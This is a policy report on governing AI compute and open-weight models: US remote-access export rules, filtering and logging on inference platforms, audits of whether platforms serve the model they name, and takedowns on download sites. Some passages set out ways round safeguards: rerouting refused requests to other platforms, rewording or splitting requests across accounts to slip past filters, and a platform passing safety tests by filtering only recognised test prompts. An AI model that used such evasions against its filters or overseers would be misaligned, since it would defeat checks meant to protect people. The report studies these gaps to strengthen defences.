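Export controls did not cover rentals because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider selling computing power over a network to be an export. It gave this advice in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a rack of Nvidia chips in Malaysia could therefore rent the same rack from someone else.

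One duty to check customers was introduced before November, as a condition for selling certain chips to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

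The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the rental gap on 19 November. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes this procedure as often reserved for emergencies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out several of the terms in the table.

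| Point | What the rule provides |
|---|---|
| Customers | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea |
| What needs a licence | Sending advanced chips or servers to a data centre, or transferring them within a foreign country, if the data centre will supply these customers with "significant" compute |
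| "Significant" | More than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones |
| Knowledge | The duty applies if the supplier knows of this use at the time of the transaction |
| Later changes | An operator that starts serving such customers above the threshold after the chips arrive needs a licence too |
| Foreign-made servers | The rule still applies, however small the American share of the product |
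| Existing services | Operators have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" |
| Exemption | Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies |
| Decisions | The Bureau reviews each application individually |

Data centres count as linked if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked data centres with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold together, though neither would alone. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how the rule adds up compute. Until it has legal advice to the contrary, an operator renting 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese customers would be wise to count all 1,000 chips together rather than count each customer's separately.

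In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip supplier therefore can't protect itself by declining to ask who will use a data centre.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

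The rule already affects business outside the United States. Nscale, a London company, rents Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, relays a Bloomberg report that Nscale will have to apply for a licence to continue. ByteDance once provided 73% of Nscale's revenue, through a unit in Singapore. Being in Singapore doesn't exempt the unit, because the rule applies based on a customer's ultimate parent company.

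It is less clear how much pressure the February deadline puts on operators. The stated consequence of missing it is future export restrictions, which would hurt a company that needs more chips much more than one that already has enough. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule's assertions about whether earlier services to Chinese companies were legal are "contestable", so getting a licence now may not settle whether those services were legal.

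### What 758 chips can do

TPP measures a chip's peak speed. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 does 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 points

Each H100 counts for 15,832 toward the threshold of 12,000,000, so an operator crosses it with its 758th H100. With chips as fast as Google's TPUv7, it would need only about 330.

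Suppose a customer uses all 758 H100s for one training run that lasts 90 days. With the same assumptions as for the bill in the previous section, 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second at 40% efficiency, the run comes to

758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP

| Legal threshold for models | Size of the 90-day run in comparison | Time 758 H100s would need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
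| EU, general-purpose model: 10²³ FLOP | 24 times as large | About 4 days |
| EU, systemic risk: 10²⁵ FLOP | About a quarter | A little over a year |
| California and New York: 10²⁶ FLOP | About a fortieth | More than ten years |

Even at full eight-bit speed without a pause, which no real run achieves, the chips would reach only about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

For training, the threshold is strict enough that it can apply to customers whose models are far too small to trigger the safety duties in California or New York. The 758 chips could train the start-up's 3×10²⁴ FLOP base model from the earlier example in about four months.

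The rule is very loose for other uses. The start-up's eight H100s score about 127,000 points, 1% of the threshold. Three H100s have 240 GB of memory between them, just enough to hold GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with strong hacking skills. A criminal group could run the model around the clock on a few rented servers, and the rule would not apply even if the group had its headquarters in Beijing.

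TPP also measures the chips available at one time, not the work they do over time. A customer could stay below the threshold with 700 H100s and, by keeping them busy for a year, complete a run of 8.8×10²⁴ FLOP, almost four times the size of the 90-day run above. Egan and Heim's measure, total operations, would include the whole year's work.

### Sorting customers by headquarters

The Bureau requires data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. To apply the rule, a data-centre operator must find out where each large customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, how many chips they can use, and whether its own sites count as linked. If the customer resells compute, the operator must also identify the final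 users, because the rule covers indirect access.

None of this requires the operator to find out whether a customer is building something dangerous. The examples below all assume 5,000 rented H100s, more than six times the threshold, at a single overseas data centre.

| Customer | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese lab that trains a language model | Yes |
| A Chinese hospital group that trains a model to read scans | Yes |
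| A Chinese online shop that runs product recommendations | No, because of the exemption |
| A German company that trains a model to write malware | No |
| An American company that removes the safeguards from open-weight models | No |

Only the exemption depends on how the customer uses the compute, and it will be hard to police. A customer that needs compute for both recommendations and language models, as ByteDance does, could rent chips for the first and switch some of them to training the second. An operator that measures power draw and network traffic might notice a large change, but would otherwise have to rely on the customer's word.

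The new restrictions, which apply to chips sent to overseas data centres or transferred within a foreign country, also leave a gap within the United States. A chip that stays in Virginia is not exported, so an American provider that rents it to a Chinese company does not appear to need this licence. The 2024 proposal would have covered such a customer, because it applied to foreigners who rented from American cloud providers.

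The rule could still improve safety indirectly. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and their developers need compute. If the Bureau refuses licences, those developers may release capable models later, which would give defenders more time. The Bureau says the rule is meant to keep compute from models that could support weapons programmes or cyber-espionage, which are safety concerns as well as military ones. But the rule is less than three weeks old, and there is no evidence yet of how it has affected any developer.

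Refusing licences can also weaken oversight. A Chinese lab that rents compute in Norway has a provider that knows its name, counts its chips and can cut it off. If the lab moves the work to Huawei chips in China, the United States loses that information and that control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls on shipments, and a refusal serves that purpose. For safety, it might be better to grant the licence on condition that the lab tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The Bureau decides case by case, so it may be able to do this. The January rule already made customer checks a condition of some chip sales.

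### Customer checks in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop, supply or use AI, so renting out chips does not by itself bring a company under it. The know-your-customer rule in the EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to check the traders who sell through them, and does not apply to people who rent servers. Both the EU and the UK require cloud companies to protect their own systems against attack, but this requirement does not cover identifying customers.

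China has a broader identity requirement. Its Cybersecurity Law obliges companies to obtain users' real identities before providing internet access, domain names, publishing or messaging services. The law ties an account to a person but does not require anyone to ask what models that person will train. The Chinese government also uses such records to control speech, so other governments may not want to copy the requirement.

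### What a safety-oriented rule would need

A rule designed for safety could keep the November rule's focus on ownership and add what Egan and Heim propose. It would also need a lighter check for smaller customers, which they leave out.

| | November 2026 rule | Safety-oriented version |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers | Only those with a parent or headquarters in the listed countries | All of them, including domestic companies and the provider's own AI teams |
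| Measure of size | Peak speed of the chips at one or more linked sites | Peak speed and total operations, across unrelated providers |
| Small customers | No checks | Verified identity, with records kept for investigators |
| Questions about use | Whether the system makes commercial recommendations | Which model, for what purpose and for which final users |
| Possible outcomes | A licence or a refusal | A report, conditions or suspension, with a right of appeal |

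Checks on large customers could support the laws on model developers, which now depend largely on developers to come forward. A provider that sees a customer approaching 10²⁵ FLOP could ask whether the customer has notified the European Commission. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it could ask for the safety framework that California requires of the biggest developers. Egan and Heim similarly suggested that providers confirm a customer's safety practices before granting access, if the government made such practices compulsory.

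Checking the identity of small customers would achieve less than checking large ones. Someone who fine-tunes a model to help with attacks could give a real name and a harmless purpose, so a verified identity would mainly help investigators after an attack. The check might also deter people who are unwilling to give their name.

### Cost and evasion

The banks' $40.7 billion bill is a poor guide to the cost of checking large customers. Banks screen millions of ordinary people, while Egan and Heim's original threshold would have covered only a handful of models, made by companies that could easily afford the paperwork. Egan and Heim expected that number to grow, however, because training compute was doubling every six to twelve months. A fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary businesses. The cost objection is stronger against verifying every small customer's identity, which would burden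 small cloud companies most.

Shell companies are a more serious problem. Because the November rule focuses on the ultimate parent, it catches a simple subsidiary in Singapore but not an owner who hides behind a nominee. Even the nationality of a known company can be disputed. Stan describes Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, as a Singapore company, while CyberScoop describes it as Chinese. Checking ownership will deter companies that have a reputation or assets to lose, but a state intelligence service can create a convincing company with real directors and a real office, and a cloud provider's compliance department is unlikely to see through it.

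Under a safety-oriented rule, hiding a Chinese parent would no longer exempt a customer, because operators would check large customers wherever they came from. A customer could still evade the rule by giving a false purpose or by structuring, which means splitting an order among providers. For example, it could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies and have 7,000 without crossing the November threshold at any of them. The providers would have to compare records to notice, and Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on how they can do so under antitrust law.

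Some users rent compute through resellers rather than directly from the provider. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer checks, and Egan and Heim would have providers investigate anyone who sublets large amounts of compute. A workable version would require each reseller to identify its customers and report the names of those above a certain size to its own supplier. A large provider could enforce this by refusing to supply resellers that did not comply, but it would still have to trust much of what the others reported.

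### Would customers move to foreign clouds?

Customers who dislike the checks could leave for a provider in another country. Egan and Heim feared that a blanket ban on Chinese customers would cost American cloud companies market share and encourage China to concentrate on its own technology.

The Nscale case suggests that moving abroad is a less effective way to avoid the rule than it used to be. American export law applies to advanced chips worldwide, including many made abroad with American technology, so a British company in Norway needs permission from the US government. To avoid the rule, a customer needs chips that American law does not cover, such as Huawei's, or an operator willing to break the law. Chinese companies together owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which limits how much work could move to them soon. If Chinese chips improved, moving abroad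 would become a more effective way to avoid the rule.

In principle, the United States could use the same control over chips to support safety checks worldwide, by selling chips only to operators that identified their customers. That would mean requiring a licence for most of the world, but the government has just formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule through the November rule. The Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system, though the government never enforced it. In most allied countries, an operator without customers from the embargoed countries therefore needs no American licence, so there is no licence that could carry such a condition.

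Those countries would have to pass their own rules. Egan and Heim again use the example of banking, where the Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and publishes a list of countries whose safeguards are too weak. The G7 governments founded the task force in 1989, 17 years after American banks' reporting duties began.

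## Moderating open-weight models on inference platforms

Many people who use a large open-weight model send text to an inference platform and pay for the tokens it processes instead of renting chips. One reason is that large models need many chips. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment guide that calls for at least 16 Nvidia H200 or H20 chips to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 with long inputs. Few small companies want to pay for that many chips around the clock.

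Because the platform has to process every prompt and every answer, it can check them, block them and trace them to an account.

### One request, from account to review

Suppose someone using a coding app asks OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for a program that steals the passwords saved in a browser. The app sends the request to a routing service, which passes it to an inference platform.

The request carries a key that identifies the account to bill. The platform can verify the account holder before issuing a key, limit requests and close the account. But the account belongs to the app or the routing service, and the platform may know nothing about the person typing. Thieves also steal keys. AWS offers an alert for unusual use of AI models by an account, a possible sign of stolen credentials, and rates the alert as low severity by default. Rate limits do little against small-scale misuse. Ansari reports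 that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute. At that rate, the hundred attempts from the earlier hacking example would take two minutes.

Routing services such as OpenRouter give customers access to many platforms through one account. The router can see all of a user's traffic and cut the user off. The platform behind it may see only one very large customer, unless the router passes on an identifier for each user. A router could also get around a platform's refusal by sending the same request to the next platform on its list, so the request would be blocked only if every platform on the list refused it.

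The platform can then run an *input filter*, usually a small model that scores the prompt against categories of harm. If the score is above a threshold, the platform blocks the request before the main model runs. If the request passes, gpt-oss-120b may refuse it because of its safety training. The platform chooses the version of the model, its numerical precision, and whether to add a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see.

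An *output filter* checks the answer in the same way and can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking prompt. Microsoft is also previewing checks on the actions an AI agent proposes and on what its tools return.

If the platform stores prompts and answers, it can look for patterns that no single request reveals, such as a user asking for a password stealer in ten pieces that each look like ordinary programming. Microsoft searches for signs of repeated abuse, selects a sample of the suspicious traffic, and has AI models review it before any employee does. After confirming abuse, Microsoft normally emails the customer and allows time to explain or fix the problem before suspending access. AWS also emails the account holder with questions and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

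### How much control this restores

An inference platform restores much of the control over its own customers' use of a model that the developer gives up by publishing the weights. The platform can watch for misuse and withdraw access, and someone who has fine-tuned away the model's own safeguards still can't remove the platform's filters.

All of this depends on the customer staying with the platform. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b, where an endpoint is one version of a model on one platform. A customer banned from one could try the other 18 or download the weights. Download sites that also run demonstrations of models, such as Hugging Face, add more places to try.

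The developer of an open-weight model also has little say over how platforms moderate it. Anthropic, by contrast, could make safety review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5, because platforms can't offer that model without its permission. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's inference platform, had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days. AWS has since taken over the review and no longer shares the text with Anthropic. An open-weight developer could get similar influence only through its licence, which Z.AI tried to do by setting a condition for large companies that host GLM-5.3.

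### Filters and logs at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

The three big cloud companies run inference platforms alongside their chip rental businesses. Their rules differ most on whether the customer has to turn filters on and how much text the company keeps.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | AWS's acceptable use policy and the terms of each outside developer's model | Microsoft's code of conduct and product terms | Google Cloud's acceptable use policy |
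| Filters | AWS may run automated abuse checks, but its configurable filter is a paid extra | On by default for all models except audio, with adjustable thresholds | Adjustable filters for four kinds of harm, and fixed ones for child abuse material and personal data |
| Text kept to detect abuse | Up to 30 days for certain closed models | Suspicious samples, for human review | 90 days as standard, 60 for designated advanced models |
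| Identity | The account and its access keys | The account, with its resource number on each request | The account and its access permissions |

The Google column relies on Ansari, who doesn't distinguish the filters on Google's Gemini models from those on the open-weight models Google hosts.

AWS describes extra input checks as something customers can add. Optional filters work for a bank that wants to keep its chatbot polite, but they don't stop a customer who intends harm, because that customer won't pay to filter their own requests. The remaining safeguards against such a customer are the model's own refusals and AWS's automated detection, which AWS says it "may" use.

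Microsoft's default is stronger, but it targets different risks from those in the leading labs' safety frameworks. Microsoft lists hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to override the model's instructions, but not hacking or biological weapons. A request for a password stealer might get past all these filters if phrased as a programming task.

Open-weight models also get less scrutiny on Bedrock than the most capable closed ones. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and it keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models if its classifiers flag it. AWS exempts gpt-oss by name and lists no other open-weight model among those whose traffic it stores for this purpose. The exemption is defensible for gpt-oss, because OpenAI found that even maliciously altered versions fell short of its "High" danger level. It would be harder to defend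 for an open-weight model with hacking skills like GLM-5.3's.

### Zero retention

Many business customers want *zero data retention*, meaning the platform never writes their prompts or the model's answers to permanent storage. Customers can choose this setting on Bedrock. If they then call a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request, as AWS's *Data retention* explains. A company can also impose the setting on all its staff.

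Microsoft makes customers apply. According to an answer on its help forum, Microsoft Q&A, the customer's control panel has no switch, and successful applicants typically have a managed enterprise contract. This favours big companies, though Microsoft also knows more about who they are.

Approval turns off storage and human review, so Microsoft can't reread old conversations, but it may still have AI models check the text as it passes through. If the models find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review to reduce the risk of further limits.

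### Uploading an altered model

Some platforms run weights that the customer supplies. Amazon Bedrock accepts customised versions of several model families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and gpt-oss. The files of a text model must be smaller than 200 GB. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* tells customers to respect the model's licence but doesn't describe any safety test.

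The AWS service terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, forbid using Bedrock to "disable or circumvent any safety filters" in the platform or its models. That might not cover someone who removes a Llama model's safeguards before uploading it, because they didn't use Bedrock to remove them. According to ConductAtlas, AWS also requires customers to follow the terms of outside developers' models. AWS can therefore cut off a user who breaks a model's licence, which usually no company is able to do.

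Foundry has accepted customers' own weights since March 2026, through a partnership with Fireworks AI, a specialist inference company. Microsoft lists fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 and K2.5, and DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2. Customers hold their accounts with Microsoft, but the models run on Fireworks AI's infrastructure.

Microsoft runs a safety test on fine-tuned models that checks for harmful responses and records only whether the model is fit to deploy. It is unclear whether weights that a customer trained elsewhere go through the same test. They should, because the people most likely to remove a model's safeguards can fine-tune it on rented chips and upload only the finished weights.

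The start-up from the earlier examples could upload its companion model to an inference platform instead of renting chips to run it. Before serving the model, the platform could send it a few hundred harmful requests and compare its answers with those of the original open-weight model. If the original refused 90% and the upload refused 5%, the platform could reject the upload or require filters that the customer can't turn off.

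### Which controls already exist

The 20 mechanisms in Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy fall into three groups. A mechanism counts as deployable if at least one major company already uses its underlying technology in a commercial product.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | Deployable now | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | Counting tokens, tracing requests to an account |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | Signing an agent's tool calls, reporting capability tests |
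| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | Filtering outputs, limiting request rates, suspending access |

The five that aren't ready include cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Such proofs exist for small models but take far too much computation for large ones.

Ansari then rates how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one. Against a state that runs the model itself, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate, because the state can use its own machines and switch off the mechanisms it doesn't want. Ansari still gives rate limits partial credit in this case, arguing that a state must go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a state with enough chips doesn't need a commercial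 platform.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. The evidence comes from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, with AWS covered in less detail. Ansari left out Microsoft's platform, Foundry, because it mostly resells OpenAI's models with extra business features. That reasoning doesn't work for open-weight models, because Foundry also offers those from several other developers.

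The taxonomy doesn't cover Together AI, Fireworks AI, OpenRouter or low-cost hosts such as DeepInfra either. It shows that the technology is on sale, which leaves open whether the smaller companies use it. Anyone relying on one of them for oversight should get answers to these questions in writing:

- Which filters run on open-weight models, and can the customer turn them off?
- How long does the company keep prompts and answers, and who may read them?
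- What must a customer prove before getting a key?
- Does the company test uploaded weights?
- Does a router tell the platform which of its users sent a request?

### Does the platform run the model it names?

A developer's safety tests provide little information about a service that runs a different model under the same name. Platforms have an ordinary commercial reason to change a model, because storing its weights at lower precision, known as *quantization*, makes it cheaper to run. Quantization can also change the model's answers.

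In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 endpoints at nine companies. The endpoints offered four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download and run for comparison. The researchers sent each endpoint 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers to each. For the smaller models they added programming and general instruction tasks. They then compared the answers with those of Meta's weights, using a distance that can be written as

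distance = match within Meta's answers + match within the platform's answers − 2 × match between the two sets

"Match" is the average share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If the match is 10% within each set and 8.5% between the two sets, the distance is 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.085 = 0.03. If both sets come from the same model, the expected distance is zero. A statistical test shows whether the measured distance is larger than chance would explain.

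Both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version counted as acceptable, but 11 of the 31 endpoints still differed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about 0.03 from the original, roughly as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, was.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored seven platforms on four criteria for openness about how they serve models and when they change them. The table combines the two audits.

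| Platform | Llama endpoints that differed, 2024 | Disclosure points out of four, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 | Not scored |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 | 3 |
| Fireworks AI | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0 of 4 | 3 |
| Together AI | 0 of 4 | 3 |
| DeepInfra | 0 of 4 | Not scored |
| Anyscale | 0 of 1 | Not scored |
| Google Vertex AI | Not tested | 3 |

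A failed test is stronger evidence than a pass, because the method misses some changes. In simulations, it typically caught about 77% of known changes, and the real audit used stricter settings that would have caught fewer. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. He did the work at Stanford, and the team didn't share it with any of the companies before publication. The results are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to any one company today.

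The platforms' disclosure scores barely differ. Most platforms lost their point for saying too little about changes such as quantization. One person scored the platforms, and a colleague checked the evidence. More usefully, Abraham and Bucknall found no model developer that published enough for an outsider to confirm that it serves the model described in its safety documents.

Newer tests suggest that differences remain common. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined 36 endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Ten used four-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the user's randomness setting. In *Token Arena*, six of the 19 gpt-oss-120b endpoints, including one from DeepInfra, were faster, lower-precision versions. These six scored about nine points lower on a mathematics test. Several of the companies labelled these versions "Turbo" or "Fast", so a careful customer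 could have known that they differed from the standard model.

*AgentProv* (2026) found signs of another kind of change, hidden instructions added to the prompt. It compared the prompt length that each endpoint reported with its own token count for the same message. Five of the nine endpoints it tested through OpenRouter reported extra tokens. The count can't show whether any hidden instructions were safety rules, formatting advice or something else.

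Customers have few ways to settle such questions themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted language models and found that customers could adopt the cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest platform only with that platform's cooperation.

### Testing refusals and the response to abuse

None of these audits measured whether platforms refuse harmful requests or what happens to accounts that keep sending them. No public test appears to compare platforms on either question. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a platform could serve Meta's exact weights and still ignore every abuse report it receives.

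Such a test could start with a private copy of one open-weight model. Researchers would send the same 200 harmful requests to the copy and to each platform that hosts the model. If the copy refused 70% and a platform blocked or refused 85%, the platform would have stopped about half of the requests that the model let through. With 200 requests per platform, a statistical test at the usual 5% significance level would detect a difference between block-or-refusal rates of 80% and 90% about four times in five. The researchers would need requests whose answers can't cause harm, such as questions about exploiting vulnerabilities that vendors fixed long ago.

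They would also send harmless requests that look suspicious, since a platform that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Where a platform accepts uploaded models, they could repeat the test with a version of the model that never refuses, so that any refusal would come from the platform. Sending the same requests through a router would show whether the router's choice of platform changes the outcome.

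Measuring how companies respond to abuse takes longer. Researchers could open accounts with each company, send a growing number of harmful requests over several weeks, and record when the company warns, slows or suspends each account. They could then open a new account to see whether the company recognises them as the same users.

The companies' rules make it risky to do this without permission. AWS bans attempts to get around its safety filters. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model developers they studied had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation, and they propose legal protection for tests in the public interest. A company's senior managers could consent to a test without telling the staff who handle abuse.

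The test requests must also be hard to recognise. Wu and colleagues explain how a platform could spot known test questions, send them to a faithful copy of the model, and give everyone else something cheaper. It could cheat on a safety test in the same way, by applying strict filters only to familiar test prompts. Researchers can make this harder by writing new requests for each round and mixing them with ordinary traffic.

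### A million requests through a filter

Filters make mistakes, and the mistakes add up on a busy platform. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These rates are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic. Out of a million requests:

- 1,000 are harmful, and the filter flags 950 of them and misses 50.
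- 999,000 are harmless, and the filter flags 9,990 of them.
- The filter raises 10,940 flags in total, of which 950, or 8.7%, are right.

At two minutes per flag, human review would take about 365 hours, or a working week for nine people. The result depends heavily on how rare misuse is and how often the filter raises a false alarm.

| Share of requests that are harmful | False alarm rate | Total flags | Flags that are right |
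|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |

Running the 10,940 flagged requests through a second filter would remove many of the false alarms. If the second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, about 1,000 requests would still be flagged, and 90% of those flags would be correct. In practice, the two filters would often make the same mistakes. For example, either could mistake a request to explain how a piece of malware works for a request to write one, because the two requests look similar.

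Counting flags by account is more promising. Someone who rewords a harmful request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one version past a filter that catches 95%, if each attempt is independent. But the platform would record about 19 flags on that account. An honest customer who sends 20 requests has only about a one in a thousand chance of getting three or more false flags. A platform that acts on several flags from one account can therefore stop persistent misuse without suspending people for one odd question.

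Counting flags per user fails when the platform can't tell users apart. A router that sends a million harmless requests a day would collect about 10,000 false flags, and 19 more from one persistent user would go unnoticed. The router would have to count each user's flags itself or pass a user identifier to the platform. A patient attacker could also spread the 20 attempts over 20 accounts, which identity checks would help prevent.

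### Privacy and legitimate security work

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles. Users of a companion app may not know which platform runs the model, let alone that its employees might read a conversation. Some businesses can't legally let an outside company keep their clients' records.

Storing only flagged text would be much less intrusive. In the first example above, the platform would keep 10,940 requests out of a million, or 1.1%. But it would lose the 50 harmful requests that the filter missed, and any dangerous project that a user had split into harmless-looking requests. AWS stores only flagged text for OpenAI's closed models but stores everything for Claude Fable 5. For most open-weight models, keeping flagged text for 30 days seems a reasonable minimum, with full storage only for models that would seriously help an attacker.

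A platform that stores no text can still count how often its filter flags a customer. But if the customer disputes a suspension, neither side can check the text to see whether the filter was wrong. Zero retention suits customers whom the platform has identified and can hold to a contract, but it is a bad default for anonymous accounts with prepaid credit.

Filters cause the most trouble for people whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, citing police analysts who review threats and healthcare workers who write notes on patients in crisis. Security researchers face the same problem when they analyse malware and test attacks on systems they are paid to protect. The 1% false alarm rate above is an average, and a security company might have 30% of its requests flagged. A rule that counts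 flags by account would immediately single out that company.

The platform could verify such a company and relax the filters for its account, while keeping a fuller log in case a criminal steals the company's access keys. The company may not want the log, since its prompts can describe flaws that its clients haven't fixed. As a compromise, the platform could encrypt the log with a key that the company holds and must produce if the platform finds signs of abuse. AWS is planning something similar for large customers of Claude Fable 5, who would hold their own encryption keys and supply their own storage.

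If a platform's filters block a verified security company's work, the company can download the weights and run the model on its own servers, where the platform can no longer see what it does. A criminal can do the same, so for open-weight models it makes sense for platforms to be strict about clearly harmful requests and more patient with merely suspicious ones.

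## Removing harmful models from download sites

People who run open-weight models themselves usually get the weights from a download site, and Hugging Face is the largest. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion, and reported that it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

The operator of a download site can delete a harmful model without the consent of the developer, the uploader or anyone running the model, but first has to find out that the model is harmful.

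### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can usually judge a post by reading it, but a model is a file of numbers whose output depends on the prompt and the software around it. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale argue that sites have to treat models as both content and tools.

A model is partly content because it can reproduce its training data. The open language model GPT-J, for example, memorised at least 1% of its training text. If users can easily extract an illegal image or document from a model, hosting the model may legally count as hosting that material, much as hosting a compressed file would. British law on child abuse images already covers data that someone could convert into such an image. But a download site rarely has the training data, and its staff may never try the prompts that produce the material.

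A model can also have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, an image editor that restores old family photos can also be used to make fake nude images of the people in them.

In an early case in 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum known for far-right hate. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but offered to keep it up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the version that people could use in a browser. Staff then decided to block it completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and Gorwa and Veale note that such a tool could be used for research on detecting toxic speech as well as for harassment.

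### What a site can do

| Step | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Upload rules | The site bans some models, or makes uploaders reduce the risks first | People who intend harm ignore the rules |
| Scanning | Software checks names, descriptions and files, or runs the model on test requests | A vague name or a slightly altered file defeats the cheap checks, and running millions of models is expensive |
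| Gated access | Users must log in, accept conditions or wait for approval | Someone who has access uploads an ungated copy |
| Reports | Users and victims tell the site about a model | Few people report a model whose page hides its purpose |
| Takedown | The site removes the files | Downloaded copies survive |
| Account bans | The site removes the uploader | The uploader opens another account |

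Hugging Face, Civitai, GitHub and ModelScope, a Chinese site, combine these steps differently.

| Site | Main rules on harmful models | What a moderator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No sexual content without consent or involving minors, and no models designed for break-ins or malicious code | The purpose of the model, or the content it produces |
| Civitai | No models of real people, since May 2025 | That the model depicts a real person |
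| GitHub | No tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, or terrorist content | The purpose of the project, judged in context |
| ModelScope | Chinese government controls on access to uncensored models | Whether the model meets the state's requirements |

GitHub looks at how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give. This approach works against people who advertise a harmful purpose, but it gives everyone else a reason to describe their projects vaguely. Civitai's rule is easier to apply because moderators don't have to prove sexual intent, but the rule also bans political satire.

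Hugging Face's policy, as archived by ConductAtlas in August 2026, requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that others could use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The site can remove content and suspend or close accounts.

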